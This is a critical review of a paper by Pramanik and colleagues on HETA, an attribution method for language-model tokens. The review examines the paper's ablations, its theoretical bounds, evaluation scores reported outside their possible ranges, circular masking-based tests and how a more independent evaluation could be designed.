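The KL loss alone has the lowest Soft-NC and Soft-NS. It is unclear whether this version still multiplies the loss by M. The description of the component test implies that it doesn't, but a separate experiment that varies β and γ keeps M in its formula even when β is zero. The two experiments share three measures, and the KL-only results are identical on all of them. If only one experiment had used M, these results should have differed.

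The last two rows raise a similar problem. Leaving out M and giving every token the same M should produce the same DSA, because the results differ only by a constant factor, which can't change the order of the tokens or their shares of the total. The DSA gap is small enough to be noise, but the two variants also score 0.68 and 0.61 on a test that compares token rankings for active and passive versions of a sentence. The reported variation between runs is below 0.04, so the variants must differ in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

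Another experiment, averaged over four models, is more favourable to the KL loss. Pramanik and colleagues took a prompt that contained the evidence for an answer and copied value vectors from one of its layers into a matched prompt that lacked the evidence. They checked whether at least one of the five top-scored tokens came from the evidence. Full HETA succeeded in 86% of cases. Without the curvature term it succeeded in 77%, without the KL loss in 73% and without M in 70%. Removing the KL loss therefore lowered the success rate more than removing the curvature term did, even though the KL loss may be weak by itself.

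### Rare tokens and the KL loss

Pramanik and colleagues say the KL loss gave a weak result because it focuses on surprisal, which lets rare but unimportant tokens dominate the attribution. Surprisal is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of a prompt token given its context. But the KL loss compares the model's output distributions with and without the token. If a very rare name in the prompt has no effect on the output, the two distributions are the same and the loss is zero.

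A token's probability in context, p(x), sets an upper limit on its KL loss if the masked model's prediction Q is the average prediction over the tokens that could fill the gap. This average includes the prediction for the actual token x with weight p(x), so masking can't divide the probability of any output by more than 1/p(x), and the KL loss is at most −log p(x). If "France" fills the gap 10% of the time, its loss can't exceed 2.30 nats, and the loss for a token with a probability of 99% can't exceed about 0.01 nats. An improbable token can have a large loss, but its loss can also be small. The limit isn't guaranteed when the token is replaced with a zero vector or a placeholder, because Q may then be very different from the average prediction.

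Rare words also tend to carry more content than words such as "of", so a correlation between rarity and KL loss could be legitimate. One could test the explanation by inserting rare, irrelevant names into prompts and comparing their losses with those of common, irrelevant words. Pramanik and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. The replacement vector may disturb the model, or masking a token may have little effect because the same evidence appears elsewhere in the input. The soft-masking scores can also favour methods that give high scores to many tokens, as Huang and Chan showed, and a few large KL losses can leave most other tokens with scores close to zero. Average scores for each version would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't give them.

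### What the theory proves

The paper's main theorem is about how well attribution scores predict the effect of masking a set of tokens. The prediction error is the absolute difference between the actual fall in the target's log-probability and the sum of the masked tokens' scores. According to the theorem, HETA has a smaller error than gradients alone or KL losses alone if masking changes the embeddings only a little and the weights are suitable.

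One premise of the bound is that each token's KL loss is within some margin of its target drop, and the bound adds this margin to the error. The margin can be large. In the earlier example where "Lyon" vanishes from the output, the KL loss is 0.49 nats and the target drop is −0.05. The two also match poorly when the output changes only slightly, because the KL loss then shrinks faster than the target drop. For "The", the KL loss is only about a tenth of the target drop.

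Pramanik and colleagues assume that the KL loss never exceeds the target drop, with negative drops counted as zero, and say they verified this for their masking schemes. But whenever masking a token makes the target more probable, the drop counts as zero and the KL loss is positive. The assumption can therefore hold only if no token in the test had this effect when masked.

The proof has a more serious flaw. It derives upper bounds on the errors of the gradient and KL methods, takes the smaller bound, and subtracts two positive terms, one for curvature and one for the target drops. HETA's scores do contain positive curvature and KL terms, but adding a positive number to a prediction reduces the error only if the prediction was too low, which the proof never shows.

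Suppose masking one token lowers the target's log-probability by 1 nat and the KL loss is also 1 nat. The KL loss alone then predicts the fall exactly, so no method can do better. With M = 0.30 and S = 0.60, HETA's score is 0.30 × (0.30 + 0.50) = 0.24, an error of 0.76. The theorem also sets no upper limit on β and γ. The subtracted terms grow with these weights, so large enough values would make the bound negative, but an absolute error cannot be negative.

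Pramanik and colleagues also claim that when tokens hardly interact, the scores add up to roughly the fall in log-probability from masking the whole prompt. This conflicts with the rescaling of M. Suppose two tokens each account for 1 nat and each have M = 0.5, a KL loss of 1 nat and no curvature. Masking both lowers the log-probability by 2 nats, but the scores are 0.25 each and add up to 0.5.

Another theorem states that HETA is the best combination of its parts, as measured by squared prediction error, when β and γ are chosen to minimise that error. This is true by definition and doesn't show that the parts are good. The experiments also fix both weights at 0.5. To support this choice, Pramanik and colleagues tried five pairs of weights that sum to one. Equal weights had the lowest faithfulness error, 0.108, compared with 0.179 for KL alone and 0.254 for curvature alone.

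### Scores outside their possible range

DSA subtracts one share of a total of 1 from another, so it must lie between −1 and 1. Yet HETA's reported values range from 4.25 to 5.10 on four models, and four of the nine other methods also score above 2. Neither the main text nor the appendix mentions rescaling. An earlier anonymous draft, *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, has the same definition and scores.

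The Soft-NS values have a similar problem. HETA scores between 2.04 and 2.60, and some other methods score below zero, but Soft-NS always lies between 0 and 1 in the version for generative models that Huang and Chan describe. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) also gives the original version for classifiers, which can be negative if the partly masked input preserves the answer less well than a fully zeroed input, but can't exceed 1 either.

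Soft-NC can exceed 1 but can't be negative, yet Pramanik and colleagues report −1.48 for attention rollout on Llama-3.1-70B, and they report the same value for all three sets of prompts. Their Soft-NC values for integrated gradients (0.13), PML (0.15) and fAML (0.46) are also identical across the three sets. Identical results on such different tasks are hard to explain.

The soft scores may be logarithms of the ratio between a method's score and the score of random attributions, the scale that Ghasemi Madani and colleagues use for Noiser. Such logarithms can be negative or above 1. But HETA's Soft-NC of 10.3 on GPT-J would then mean a score about 30,000 times that of random attributions, or more than 1,000 times with base-2 logarithms. Anyone planning to rely on these numbers should check the code linked in the paper for a conversion.

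The averages don't match either. In the main results for GPT-J, HETA's Soft-NC is 10.3, 9.2 and 3.8 on the three sets of prompts, an average of 7.8. The component test gives an average of 9.78 for the same method, model and prompt sets. The reported variation between runs is much too small to explain the difference.

The reported running times and memory use also raise questions. Doubling a prompt's length doubles the number of masked runs and makes each one longer, but the paper gives the same time for GPT-J, 455 seconds per 1,000 examples, at 512 and 1,024 tokens. The experiments with Llama-3.1-70B ran on a single processor with 80 GB of memory, although the model's weights take about 140 GB at the usual 16-bit precision. The paper doesn't mention compressing them.

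An ordinary deletion test gives a more believable estimate of HETA's advantage. LongRA is a set of prompts in which a word such as "Japan" should lead to "Tokyo" despite a distracting sentence. On these prompts with GPT-J, HETA has an average drop of 0.60, compared with 0.59 for GiLOT, 0.57 for ReAGent and 0.52 for integrated gradients. Results may vary by as much as 0.04 between runs, so HETA and GiLOT are effectively tied. By contrast, HETA's Soft-NC on the same model and prompts is about six times ReAGent's.

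### When masking judges masking

HETA computes part of its score by masking, so a masking test can't detect errors that it shares with HETA. If the masked model favours one answer, tokens supporting the other answer get inflated KL losses. An attribution based on KL losses then inflates those tokens' scores by the same amount, and this counts as agreement in the test.

This can make the test score a flawed attribution above a perfect one. Suppose that each token's masking loss is u + e, where u is how much the model relies on the token and e is an effect of the strange input. Suppose also that u and e are uncorrelated and have equal variance across tokens. A perfect attribution, which reports u, has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the test. An attribution that reports the masking loss has a correlation of 1 with the test, even though its correlation with u is also only 0.71.

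This advantage is limited for HETA, which only partly overlaps with the soft tests. HETA masks one token at a time and computes a KL divergence, while the soft tests zero many embeddings at random and compute a Hellinger distance. If HETA also masks by zeroing, it shares the tests' removal operator. But circularity doesn't seem to explain HETA's lead. If it did, the KL loss alone should have scored highest among the single components, but it scored lowest on both soft tests.

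Some of HETA's competitors have the same kind of advantage. ReAGent replaces a random 30% of the tokens with guesses from RoBERTa and measures how far the target's probability falls. If the probability fell, it raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers the others, and if the probability rose, it does the opposite. It repeats this until the model still has the target among its top three predictions after the lowest-scored 70% of tokens are replaced. This stopping rule is a sufficiency test, so when Zhao and Shan evaluated ReAGent with Soft-NS, they were partly measuring what they had built it to achieve. The overlap is smaller because their evaluation zeroes embeddings rather than inserting RoBERTa's guesses.

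### What patching and annotations add

Pramanik and colleagues also tested HETA with activation patching, which leaves the prompt unmasked and replaces some of the model's internal activations with those from another run. For each top-scored token, they replaced what it contributed to the target position and measured the fall in the target's log-probability. Over 2,000 examples on GPT-J, HETA's token rankings correlated with these falls at 0.78. The correlation was 0.53 for HETA without M and 0.49 for attention rollout.

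Patching uses activations from a real input, which are less strange to the model than a zero vector. But this experiment intervenes on the connections into the target position, which M also tries to trace, so it may favour M. It tests no version of HETA with only the KL loss or without it, and has no leave-one-out baseline, so it doesn't show whether masking helped. The effects are also modest: patching HETA's top five tokens lowered the target's log-probability by an average of 0.143, or about a 13% fall in its probability.

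A baseline called causal tracing, which ranks tokens by the effects of interventions alone, had a puzzlingly low correlation of 0.62. Pramanik and colleagues say this is because it lacks the curvature and KL terms. But a ranking based on the same interventions should match their effects almost perfectly, so the baseline must have used a different intervention.

The annotation test uses the 2,000 examples that join a story to a science passage. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the tokens needed to answer each question, and a token counted as relevant only if both models marked it. Two human experts checked 200 examples and found that about 93% of the marked tokens were correct and that the models had marked about 88% of the tokens they should have. The labels are therefore good evidence of which tokens are needed to answer the question.

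They are weaker evidence of which words the tested model used. One question asks where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place. Llama-3.1-70B could probably answer "leaves" without the passage, so a faithful attribution might give the marked words low scores. Deleting the passage and asking again would identify such questions. The relevant passage also always comes after the story, so a method that favours recent tokens would do well. Putting the passage first in half of the examples would remove that advantage.

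### Designing a more independent test

The experiment that copied value vectors between prompts comes closest to the test HETA needs, because the researchers knew which tokens had supplied the evidence. A more direct test would plant an invented fact in a prompt, as other researchers have done, and confirm that changing the fact changes the model's answer. The test should vary the fact's position and include some prompts that state the fact twice or split it into two parts the model has to combine, because masking one token at a time is most likely to fail on those prompts.

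To measure what HETA adds, the test should compare the full score with I alone, M × I and M × S, using the same removal operator throughout. Repeating the comparison with a different operator would show whether the results depend on the choice of operator. The most important baseline is I alone, the plain KL loss, because it is easier to compute and interpret than the full score. If M × I did as well as full HETA, there would be little reason to calculate second derivatives.
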